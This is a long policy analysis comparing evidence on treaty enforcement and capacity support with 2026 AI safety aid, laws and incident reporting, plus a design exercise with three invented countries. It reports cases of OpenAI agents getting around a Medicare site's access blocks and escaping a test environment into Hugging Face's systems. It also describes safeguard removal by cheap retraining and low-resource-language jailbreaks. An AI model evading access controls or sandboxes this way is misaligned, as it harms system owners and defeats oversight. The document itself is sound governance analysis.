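Studies that measured a treaty's effect from the date of signing found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification or from the date it became law. Hoffman and colleagues interpret this as evidence that much of a treaty's effect comes from socialisation, in which officials come to accept a norm through negotiation, publicity and contact with one another before the treaty is binding.

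The timing of a policy change cannot by itself establish why a government made it. *Before ratification* argues that a government may change its policies early because it wants the other side to ratify a treaty. Suppose two countries negotiate a treaty that benefits both, but one country's parliament is reluctant. The other government can win over undecided members by adopting policies they like before they vote. It would then be acting for the treaty's expected benefits, not from a new belief about what is right. A study that only measures changes after ratification would miss the early change, whatever its cause.

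Socialisation and enforcement could also work together. Governments may negotiate more seriously if they know a breach will have consequences, and so change their policies before anyone can impose a penalty. The review also found that smaller negotiating groups were more successful, but this may be because their members already agreed.

### Why studies of ILO conventions disagree

Research on the ILO's own treaties is just as divided. Samwer, in *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards*, used data on 132 countries from 1981 to 2011 and estimated an equation of this form:

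workers' rights this year = β × (core conventions ratified by last year) + controls + country effect + year effect

Until 1998, each additional ratification was associated with a score 0.026 points lower on a workers' rights index that runs from 0 to 2. Afterwards, the difference was 0.036 points. The controls include income, democracy, trade and foreign investment. At the later rate, a country that had ratified all seven conventions in the study would score about a quarter of a point lower than if it had ratified none. Samwer also found worse treatment of unions in practice, using a separate index for 1985 to 2002.

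Peksen and Blanton had found a similar pattern and argued that governments ratify to gain reputation and trade while neglecting the standards at home. But *Reporting Compliance* (Ma 2024) cites older studies in which ratification often preceded higher wages and more welfare spending. Ma also compared ILO procedures and found that union law improved after ratification, and that both law and practice improved after complaints.

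Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A government can amend its union law to match a convention and still arrest organisers, so a study of laws and a study of arrests may both be right. Counting conventions also gives a promise about child labour the same weight as one about unions, though promises about unions threaten more governments.

The timing of ratification may explain more of it. After the Soviet Union broke up, new states signed conventions quickly, before they could apply them and while their workers were living through an economic collapse. The ILO's offer of help also encouraged governments to ratify first and reform later. Samwer allowed one year for ratification to take effect, which is a short time to build an inspectorate.

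The index relies on the US State Department's human rights reports, and the standards used in those reports may have changed. If their writers became stricter, a country's score could fall without any change in its factory conditions. Samwer added variables to correct for this but could not be sure they removed the whole problem.

These results are weak evidence against promotion because the 1998 Declaration applied to every ILO member at once, which left no comparison group, and the equation does not include how much assistance each country received. Samwer expected conventions to work best in countries moving towards democracy. In those countries, the estimate for general labour rights was positive but not statistically significant, and the estimate for the treatment of unions remained negative.

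### Labour clauses in trade agreements

American trade agreements usually allow penalties for labour violations, while EU agreements have mostly relied on dialogue. The two approaches also seem to work at different times, which makes it harder to compare sanctions with dialogue directly. Moonhawk Kim, a political scientist, found in 2012 that countries hoping for an American agreement tended to improve labour rights before signing it. Evgeny Postnikov and Ida Bastiaens reported in 2014 that EU agreements with labour clauses led to improvements afterwards, which they attributed to dialogue and the involvement of unions and other groups.

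An evaluator who looked only at the years after signing could conclude that dialogue works and penalties do not, because the gains under American agreements came before signing and would already be in the baseline. Those gains still would not prove that the penalties mattered, since a government may improve its laws to win access to the American market, regardless of whether the agreement penalizes later violations.

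Aid makes it harder to compare trade clauses with and without penalties, because countries that accept penalties may also receive less aid. World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements* reports that countries accepting enforceable clauses on non-trade matters tended to receive less aid for labour conditions and civil rights. Non-enforceable environmental clauses were associated with more aid overall, but only in EU agreements. To separate the effects of penalties and aid, a researcher would need to record the aid each country received for labour inspection, as well as the wording of its agreement.

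### A stronger test: the tobacco treaty

One way to evaluate an agreement is to ask officials whether it changed anything. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* used this method in four rich countries to study a voluntary code on recruiting foreign health workers. Four years after the WHO adopted the code, most of the people interviewed reported no significant policy change as a direct result. Interviews can show that officials have not read a code, but an official who sees recruitment fall cannot easily know whether it would have fallen without the code.

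*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) judged a treaty by its effect on actual behaviour. Governments adopted the treaty in 2003 to reduce smoking, and 181 countries later accepted it. Cigarette consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so a further fall after 2003 would not by itself show that the treaty worked. The study tested whether consumption fell faster after 2003.

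The researchers collected national figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which smoked more than 95% of the world's cigarettes. They could not use the main existing dataset because its makers had smoothed the figures, which would hide any sudden change. They then ran an interrupted time series analysis, which projects the earlier trend forward and looks for a break:

yearly change in cigarettes per adult = a + b × year + c × (1 after 2003, otherwise 0) + d × (years since 2003)

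The coefficient *c* would be negative if the treaty had sped up the decline at once, and *d* would be negative if it had sped up the decline more each year. The estimate for *c* was +24 (95% confidence interval −1 to +49), and the estimate for *d* was +1.7 (−3 to +7). Neither estimate differs significantly from zero at the 5% level, and both are in the direction of a slower decline.

A second method predicted consumption from each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted. A gap of up to 364 would have been within the 95% prediction range, so this method also found no clear global change. The result was the same when the analysis started from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year the treaty became binding in each country.

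The global average combined opposite results in richer and poorer countries. By 2013, the average adult in rich countries was smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the second method predicted, while the average adult in poor and middle-income countries was smoking over 500 more. Rising incomes had made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, and the EU required strict tobacco controls from countries that wanted to join. Tobacco companies may also have moved their marketing to places with weaker rules, in which case the treaty could have helped some countries at the expense of others.

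Good evidence shows that tobacco taxes and smoking bans work when a government carries them out, and this study does not show otherwise. The treaty may have added little because it had no means of enforcement, because poorer governments lacked the capacity to apply it, or both. Almost every country joined, so the researchers could not compare members with a large group of similar countries outside the treaty. Ten years may also have been too short to show an effect. Still, the design is stronger than most, because the researchers fixed the main date in advance and tested for a break in people's behaviour. When the study came out, a review of all quantitative evaluations of international law had found only one other quasi-experiment, meaning a study that imitates an experiment without assigning anyone at random.

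### What to fix before a programme starts

The tobacco researchers had to assemble their own data and argued that governments should have supplied it in their reports under the treaty. A funder can avoid this problem by choosing the main outcome and paying someone independent to measure it several times before announcing the programme. The funder should keep the raw figures as well as the averages.

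If a programme encourages developers to report AI incidents, a rise in reports could mean more honesty or more accidents. A better measure is the share of known incidents that developers report, which requires learning about incidents from another source, such as users or outside researchers. The organisers of a course for government testers could judge it by giving the testers a model with a weakness the organisers already know about and checking whether the testers find it.

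The funder should also write down why it chose each country and keep measuring those it turned away. If more governments apply than it can afford to help at once, it can draw lots to decide who goes first, much as researchers did with inspection dates in Cambodia. Those still waiting serve as the comparison group.

It also has to decide how small an effect would still justify the cost, because that determines how many countries it needs. A common rule of thumb is

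countries in each group ≈ 16 × (typical variation ÷ smallest effect worth finding)²

This gives about an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. "Typical variation" is the standard deviation, which measures how much results differ between countries. If that is 15 points, detecting a 20-point effect takes nine countries in each group. Detecting the 5-point effect in the earlier example takes 144 in each group, or 288 in all, which is more countries than exist. The funder would do better to compare individual companies, offices or testing teams, if it can help some of them and not others. There are too few frontier developers for such a comparison, so their evaluators will have to rely on detailed records of each developer's tests over time.

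Funders should also measure likely harms from the start. In Bangladesh, a count of children working in clothing factories would have made the threatened American import ban look like a success, because it would not have shown where the dismissed children went.

If assistance and penalties begin in the same month, evaluators will not be able to separate their effects. The funder can ask governments to start them at different times in different places. It should also record when each offer or threat became public, since people may react long before any money or penalty arrives.

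## AI safety assistance and AI safety law in 2026

Penalties for breaking AI safety laws are now in force, but most of the money for capacity support has not arrived. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models since August. The largest fund proposed to help poorer countries with AI still had no named donor in late November.

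Most of the planned aid would help countries use AI rather than make it safe. A grant that gives a rural clinic an AI diagnostic tool may help its patients, but it does not teach anyone to check whether the tool gives dangerous advice in the local language or whether the model behind it would help someone attack the clinic's computers. Some spending can serve both purposes. The same computers can run an app for farmers or a safety test, so a donor has to look at how officials use them.

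### The UN's proposed fund

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). According to A News, the fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what Guterres called inclusive ecosystems, with no separate item for safety.

By November he was linking the fund to safety more directly. He and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. He presented the fund there as a way to narrow the gap between countries in their ability to manage AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But the hosts' closing call included no named donors or firm financial commitments, Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*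 reported.

Three billion dollars would be about three times the current three-year budget of the Montreal Protocol's fund. Divided evenly among the 134 developing countries in the G77 group, it would give each about $22 million. A tenth of one country's share would pay eight testers $60,000 a year for more than four years. A country could easily spend its whole share on computing power, so the effect on safety depends heavily on how the fund's managers divide the money.

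Researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, according to a UN official cited by Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of GPUs that several countries would share. Sharing would suit safety testing because a small team needs a lot of computing power for a few weeks after a new model comes out and much less between releases.

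Poor countries also lack people who can respond to incidents. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). These teams deal with cyberattacks by both people and AI agents, so a country that set one up would benefit even if no AI agent ever attacked it.

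### Aid for using AI

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) have a larger plan than the UN fund. They want to bring together $1 billion a year for ten years, beginning in five African countries and reaching twenty by the end of 2027. In each country they would look for ways to raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and find investors. UNDP (2026) gives the examples of voice advice for farmers, credit tools for market traders, maintenance systems for factories and decision support for clinics, none of which is safety work. Part of the money would come from private investors, who expect a return, and a test that finds a fault in a model rarely earns one. Safety work would probably need separate grants or a condition attached to the financing.

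China is building its own institution. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Most are low- and middle-income countries, and Mills describes the organisation as emphasising technology transfer and development more than safety. However, a Chinese plan for AI cooperation released at the same conference includes security governance among its eight areas. The organisation is only a few months old, so it is too early to judge how much its members will spend on development and how much on safety.

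The United States also offers help through Pax Silica, an initiative it leads to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million to build a system that speeds up and tracks shipments, starting in Panama's ports. Like the Labor Department's money for shipyards, this funding mainly serves American economic interests, and it would not help Panama test AI models.

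| Programme | Help with using AI | Help with making AI safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed UN fund | Skills, data and computing power | Possible, but not a separate item |
| African Development Bank and UNDP | Projects in farming, trade, industry and health | None among the announced examples |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Technology transfer | Unclear; China's wider plan includes security |
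| Pax Silica | Supply of chips and minerals | None in the July offer |
| Network of AI safety institutes | None | Joint tests and shared methods |

### What a small country can test

The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the South Centre (2026). The panel reviews evidence and has no funds to distribute. In its November brief on capacity, described in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel argues that a country can use existing AI systems, adapt models that anyone may download, or build its own. All three options require data, the area where the panel found the least investment.

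Most of that advice is about using AI, but one finding directly concerns safety. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that people can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The panel points to tests that countries develop with native speakers.

Such a test is fairly simple. Native speakers translate a set of dangerous requests, put them to the model in English and in their own language, and count how often it refuses in each. If it refuses 95 of 100 requests in English and 70 in a Caribbean creole, someone who switches to the creole gets 30 answers instead of five. The speakers also have to read the answers, because a reply full of mistakes may be useless to an attacker.

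A developer in San Francisco may find this work hard to do well, while a university in Bridgetown could do it for little money. The results would protect people elsewhere too, since an attacker in any country can use translation software. But the testers can start only after the model is on sale, unless the developer grants them early access.

Ten governments, counting the EU as one, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In 2025, members tested models together in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. The network comes closer to capacity support for safety than any of the larger programmes, but it reaches few poor countries, and Kenya was its only African founder.

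Two other networks might spread these skills further. The UN supports a network of 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Governments in South-East Asia have an AI safety network, which Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* gives as an example of smaller states pooling resources.

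### A forum for every country

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined an international discussion of AI.

The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others ranked safety first. These priorities partly overlap, because a government without testers needs capacity before it can do much about safety. But many governments also want capacity for growth, so a donor that follows their ranking may pay for chips and apps.

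The Dialogue has no fund, so its effect depends on what governments agree to do afterwards. The second session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are expected to look for common understandings on the main issues, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The General Assembly has not yet provided for a third session.

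At Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. It would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that countries could make different choices but should use comparable evaluations and share information about serious incidents and near misses. These proposals all promote safety norms rather than enforce them with penalties such as fines.

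### What companies have promised

Governments have also used promotion with developers. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework, and ten had done so when METR counted in 2025. The G7, a group of rich democracies, has a reporting framework in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they find and manage risks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. This resembles reporting to the ILO, except that no Committee of Experts questions what developers write. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted in June.

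The most systematic check on such promises covers an earlier set that companies made to the White House in 2023. In 2025, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so that score may reflect secrecy as much as neglect. Even so, outsiders could not confirm that most of the companies were keeping this promise.

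According to The Next Web (2026), the UN's scientific panel found in July 2026 that more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of guidelines exist, but that researchers have rarely tested whether they work. It also found that developers still carry out many of the safety assessments themselves.

In September 2026, American technology companies accepted a voluntary safety code at a meeting with President Trump, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. By November 18, heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, which French President Macron promoted.

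An American order of June 2026 shows that a voluntary arrangement can leave a lot out. It lets developers give the federal government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but Tanner and colleagues note that it does not mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives only a consultative role to the standards institute that houses the government's AI testers. Those testers have separate agreements with five leading developers, but it is unclear whether the two arrangements will be connected.

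### Laws that carry fines

The EU and three American states have turned some of these promises into duties. Three of the laws compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main targets | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Large developers with revenue above $500 million |
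| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU law requires the most of developers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of the data used to train it. Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for reporting incidents, depending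 on the harm. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the law still applies to it.

The Commission can demand documents, test models and order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. It gained the power to fine developers four months ago, and they have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The EU has delayed the law's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI by 16 months.

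California's law mainly requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. This gives legal force to the kind of promise that companies made at the Seoul summit. The law may also encourage developers to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break than one with numerical thresholds. It protects employees who report dangers, which gives the state a source of evidence besides the company.

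New York has opened registration for the developers its law will cover. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also starts in January 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, which outsiders can't do from a published document or an incident report.

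The fines differ greatly in size. An EU fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue, so a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year could be fined $600 million. The same developer earns $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, in less than half an hour. The California fine alone would not deter it from skipping a test to gain a few days' lead, even if the state caught every offender. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity and lawsuits could cost much more. None of the four laws has been in force long enough to show whether its penalties change what developers do.

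The Council of Europe's AI convention sets no fines. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, is separate from the EU. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the UK and the EU signed on the first day. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. Governments that join must make sure AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and can exempt national security. They report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss their failures but cannot punish them.

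### Which developers the laws can reach

The EU law applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based. A developer based outside the EU has to appoint a representative there. The Commission can fine an American or Chinese company, but its strongest threat is to shut the company out of a market of about 450 million people. The United States had the same kind of leverage over Cambodian clothing factories.

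The American state laws also apply to companies based elsewhere, but in practice they matter most for developers with offices, customers or assets in the United States, where a court can enforce a judgment. The $500 million revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a foreign laboratory could train a very powerful model, sell little, and escape most of the duties.

Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to control. A government can fine the developer or ban companies from selling the model, but it can't recall the copies people already have, so only what the developer does before release makes much difference.

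### The Medicare breach

A case in Australia shows what can happen when a capable company and a fairly capable government lack an adequate arrangement for reporting. In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation that required an agent to research public spending on medicines. A statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, repeatedly blocked the agent. The agent found a way around the blocks and reached non-public files.

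The information was not very sensitive. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Services Australia, which runs the site, said the agent had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still checking that claim in September.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent got in on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The message went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. Five days later, the agency told the national cyber security centre.

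Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken far too long, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted that the company's procedures had not been good enough. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The 84 days consist of two delays. The first lasted at least 44 days, during which neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew that anything had happened. Better monitoring of agents by OpenAI or better detection by Services Australia would have shortened this delay, but a legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would not have.

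The second delay, between discovery and the email, lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found the breach. A duty to report could have shortened this delay. OpenAI met the ability condition because it had the staff to investigate and an address to write to. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the email forward by at least a week, but a 15-day deadline might have made no difference if OpenAI found the breach at the end of August.

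The existing AI laws would probably not have helped Australia much. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that reads statistical files would not obviously qualify. If it did, OpenAI would have to report to California's emergency services office, not to the government whose computers its agent had entered. European law directs reports to EU officials and national authorities. Its duties mainly concern models on the European market, and OpenAI's researchers were using an internal model.

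On 16 September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases, which did not include the Medicare breach. OpenAI puts cases that affect another organisation on its "Slow Track", partly because early publication could expose a weakness before the victim has fixed it. This is a poor reason to delay telling the victim, though it is a good reason to delay telling the public.

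Australia also had weaknesses. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that government emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra too. These problems arose even though Australia is rich and has its own AI safety institute. In a country without an incident response team, an email from OpenAI might not have reached anyone who could act on it.

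The Australian government has set up a taskforce to examine whether OpenAI broke the law and whether the law suits AI agents. Australia already prohibits computer intrusions, but that ban does not itself require anyone to report an intrusion promptly. The taskforce's findings will inform legislation on AI standards. A mailbox monitored around the clock could be set up before that legislation passes.

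### California's suit against OpenAI

In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

A lawsuit can deal with conduct that no reporting rule anticipated, and its cost to a company may far exceed a fixed fine. But it comes after the harm, and a court may take years to decide. The state will also have to show what OpenAI knew and what better safeguards would have done. OpenAI holds most of that evidence, much as employers did in the Guatemalan labour case. If the state relies on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, other developers may disclose less.

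Foreign governments can sue as well. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Altman over the use of the company's technology in connection with a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. A province or small country can bring such a case without its own AI safety law, but it needs lawyers, evidence and a court whose judgment the company can't ignore.

### Where governments stand on binding rules

The US government opposes binding international rules. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation at the February summit in New Delhi, as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States nevertheless signed the summit's declaration, which contained only voluntary measures. The June order on early access expressly rules out a compulsory licence for new models, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the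 Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. Binding American rules therefore come from the states, and a court or Congress could still weaken them.

The US government does use pressure for other purposes. A June 2026 presidential memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Some developers impose such limits for safety reasons, so this penalty could work against a safety norm.

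Chinese law requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public in China. Abroad, China prefers to promote cooperation and development. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored, and it wants the World AI Cooperation Organization to have its headquarters in Shanghai. These policies are compatible because China keeps control over its own developers and offers other governments technology without asking them to accept inspections.

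Neither the United States nor China had publicly committed to the Bridgetown call when the summit ended, according to Berliner Zeitung. The United States sent a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. The two countries together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's July report, so a framework without them would cover few of the most capable models.

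The EU has gone furthest in binding developers by law, although its delay to the rules on high-risk uses shows that it also worries about the cost to its companies. In Geneva, its representative warned against a race to the bottom. The European Commission and 32 countries have also signed a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier models. Macron wants to go further and make market access conditional on agreement with the principles of the Paris Call.

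Developing countries hold differing positions, but as a group they ask first for money, skills and computing power, and many fear that rules written elsewhere will keep them from using AI. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) describes a diplomatic meeting where participants wanted countries to recognise one another's rules, so that poorer countries would not get locked into a system that did not suit them. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) reports that the Delhi declaration, which 88 countries and international organisations endorsed, offers a voluntary collection of testing tools and benchmarks that any country could adapt.

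In Bridgetown, Mottley asked for something stronger. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and she wants that power to be a condition of the sale. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, is too small a market to impose such a condition alone, because a developer could stop selling there.

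## Choosing instruments for an AI safety norm

A group of countries might be able to impose the conditions that Barbados cannot impose alone. Suppose such a group adopts a norm that developers must test models for dangerous capabilities before release and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Three invented governments belong to the group. Ardenia has no testers. Belmora has a testing institute, but developers do not give it their models before release. Castria hosts a frontier developer.

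### Wording the norm

The group should settle the wording first, since that takes little effort. If the norm requires tests only before "release", it would leave out a model that a developer uses only in its own research, like the one that entered the Medicare website in Australia. The norm should therefore also require tests before a developer lets a model act on computers outside the company. "Serious incident" should include breaking into someone else's system, even if nobody is hurt, and the developer should tell the victim as well as its own regulator.

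The group could add a duty to review agents' activity within 14 days, because a 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the weeks in which nobody noticed the Medicare breach. If that review had caught the breach, the Australian agency would have heard about it within 17 days instead of 84.

Each government then needs a different package.

| | Ardenia | Belmora | Castria |
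| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle | No staff or equipment | No early access to models | Fear of losing a lead |
| Help | Testers, computing time, shared tests | A secure test site and joint tests | Clear definitions, research on faster tests |
| Inspection | A trial test with a known answer | Checks on its security and on the developer's test records | Evaluators inside the developer, yearly audits |
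| Consequence | Next part of the grant withheld | The model waits to enter Belmora's market | Suspension of the model, fine based on turnover |
| What triggers it | Funded posts stay empty for six months, or officials ignore a warning | Two refusals of access | A skipped test or late report |

### Ardenia: no testers

Ardenia fails the ability condition, so threatening it with sanctions would achieve nothing yet. But it can start receiving incident reports within weeks. This requires one well-publicised address and a few people to monitor it day and night, and Ardenia could share both with its neighbours.

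Testing takes longer to set up. Published budgets give some idea of the cost. The UK's institute has about £66 million a year, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. Ardenia needs less, because it can reuse tests that other institutes have written. The figures below are assumptions for a small institute in a country with modest salaries.

| Item | Cost per year |
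| --- | --- |
| Twelve staff at $60,000 | $720,000 |
| 64 rented GPUs for eight weeks, at $3 an hour each | $258,000 |
| Use of commercial models, outside experts and native speakers | $200,000 |
| Secure office, equipment and travel | $300,000 |
| Total | $1,478,000 |

The salaries are the least certain part of the estimate. A developer could offer a good tester several times $60,000, and doubling the pay would bring an institute's total to about $2.2 million a year. At the lower salary, a hundred institutes would cost around $150 million a year, less than half the yearly budget of the Montreal Protocol's fund. But finding the 1,200 testers they would need would be much harder than finding the money, so regional institutes make more sense for most small countries.

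Even a regional institute might take two or three years to become useful, and developers will release several generations of models in that time. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would monitor companies as a service for governments that lack their own inspectors. Ardenia could avoid the delay in a similar way, by using borrowed testers from the first month and replacing them as its own staff gained experience. The ILO's monitors in the Cambodian factory programme were also meant to be temporary but are still there, so the agreement should fix a date by which Ardenia's staff run a test alone.

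Help of this kind can also spread dangerous knowledge. To judge whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, a tester must know what useful advice looks like. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to learn technological secrets. A model's safeguards are also easy to remove. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid them by retraining models on as few as ten examples, for under $0.20.

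Ardenia's testers therefore should not receive a model's weights or permission to retrain it. They can question the model over a monitored connection and focus on whether its safeguards work in local languages. A few institutes with strict security can run the biological tests and share their conclusions without the details.

The donor should start with a trial in which it already knows what Ardenia's testers ought to find. If they miss it, they need more training. If they find it but their ministers do nothing, the problem is no longer a lack of ability, and the donor should withhold the next part of the grant. Other members should then also stop relying on Ardenia's approval of a model.

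### Belmora: testers without models

More training would not help Belmora. It first has to find out who is refusing access, because it may not be the developer. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* describes a real case from September 2026. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK's institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

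If Castria's government is blocking access, a penalty would punish the developer for obeying its own government. Belmora should negotiate with Castria instead. It could offer to let Castrian officials inspect its test site, and to send its testers to Castria if the model can't leave the country. Joint tests would give Belmora less independence but would be far better than waiting for the release.

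If the developer is refusing, Belmora could pass a law that bans the sale of a new model there until the institute has had it for 30 days. Suppose the developer expects the model to bring in an extra $1 billion a year and keeps 40% of that after running costs. It then keeps about $33 million from a month of worldwide sales. If Belmora buys 2% of them, the delay costs the developer only about $670,000, and it may prefer to sell there late or not at all. If Belmora acts with countries that buy another 28%, the delay costs $10 million.

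That may be enough, because allowing the test is a fairly small burden on the developer. The penalty only has to outweigh the expense of supporting the testers and the risk of a leak, and Belmora can reduce that risk by improving its security. One refusal could have an innocent cause, such as a rushed launch or a legal problem, so the waiting rule should start only if the developer refuses again after Belmora has fixed whatever the developer objected to.

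### Castria: a developer in a race

Castria's developer has testers, so it meets the ability condition, but it may still profit from skipping a month of tests. On the same assumptions, releasing a month early is worth $33 million. Suppose the regulator catches half of all skipped tests.

| Penalty if caught | Expected cost to the developer | Enough to deter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine of $1 million | $0.5 million | No |
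| Model suspended for two months | $33 million | About even |
| Model suspended for three months | $50 million | Yes |
| Fine of 3% of turnover, with turnover of $20 billion | $300 million | Yes |

With the $1 million fine, the incentive condition holds only if the developer also expects to lose more than $32 million through damage to its reputation. That threshold would hardly change even if the regulator caught every offender. The turnover fine deters the developer as long as the regulator catches more than about one offender in 18.

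These results depend on how much launching a month earlier is worth. If an early launch would win customers from a rival for years, the gain could be ten times larger, or $330 million, and even the turnover fine would then be too small. A suspension adjusts for part of this difference automatically, because the developer loses more for each month that a more profitable model is off the market. As a rule of thumb, the suspension should be longer than the time saved divided by the chance of being caught.

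Suspension also hurts customers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. A hospital that relies on a model should not lose it because the developer skipped a test, unless the model is dangerous. Castria could bar new sales and let existing customers go back to the previous version. For models with downloadable weights, Castria needs to see the test results before release.

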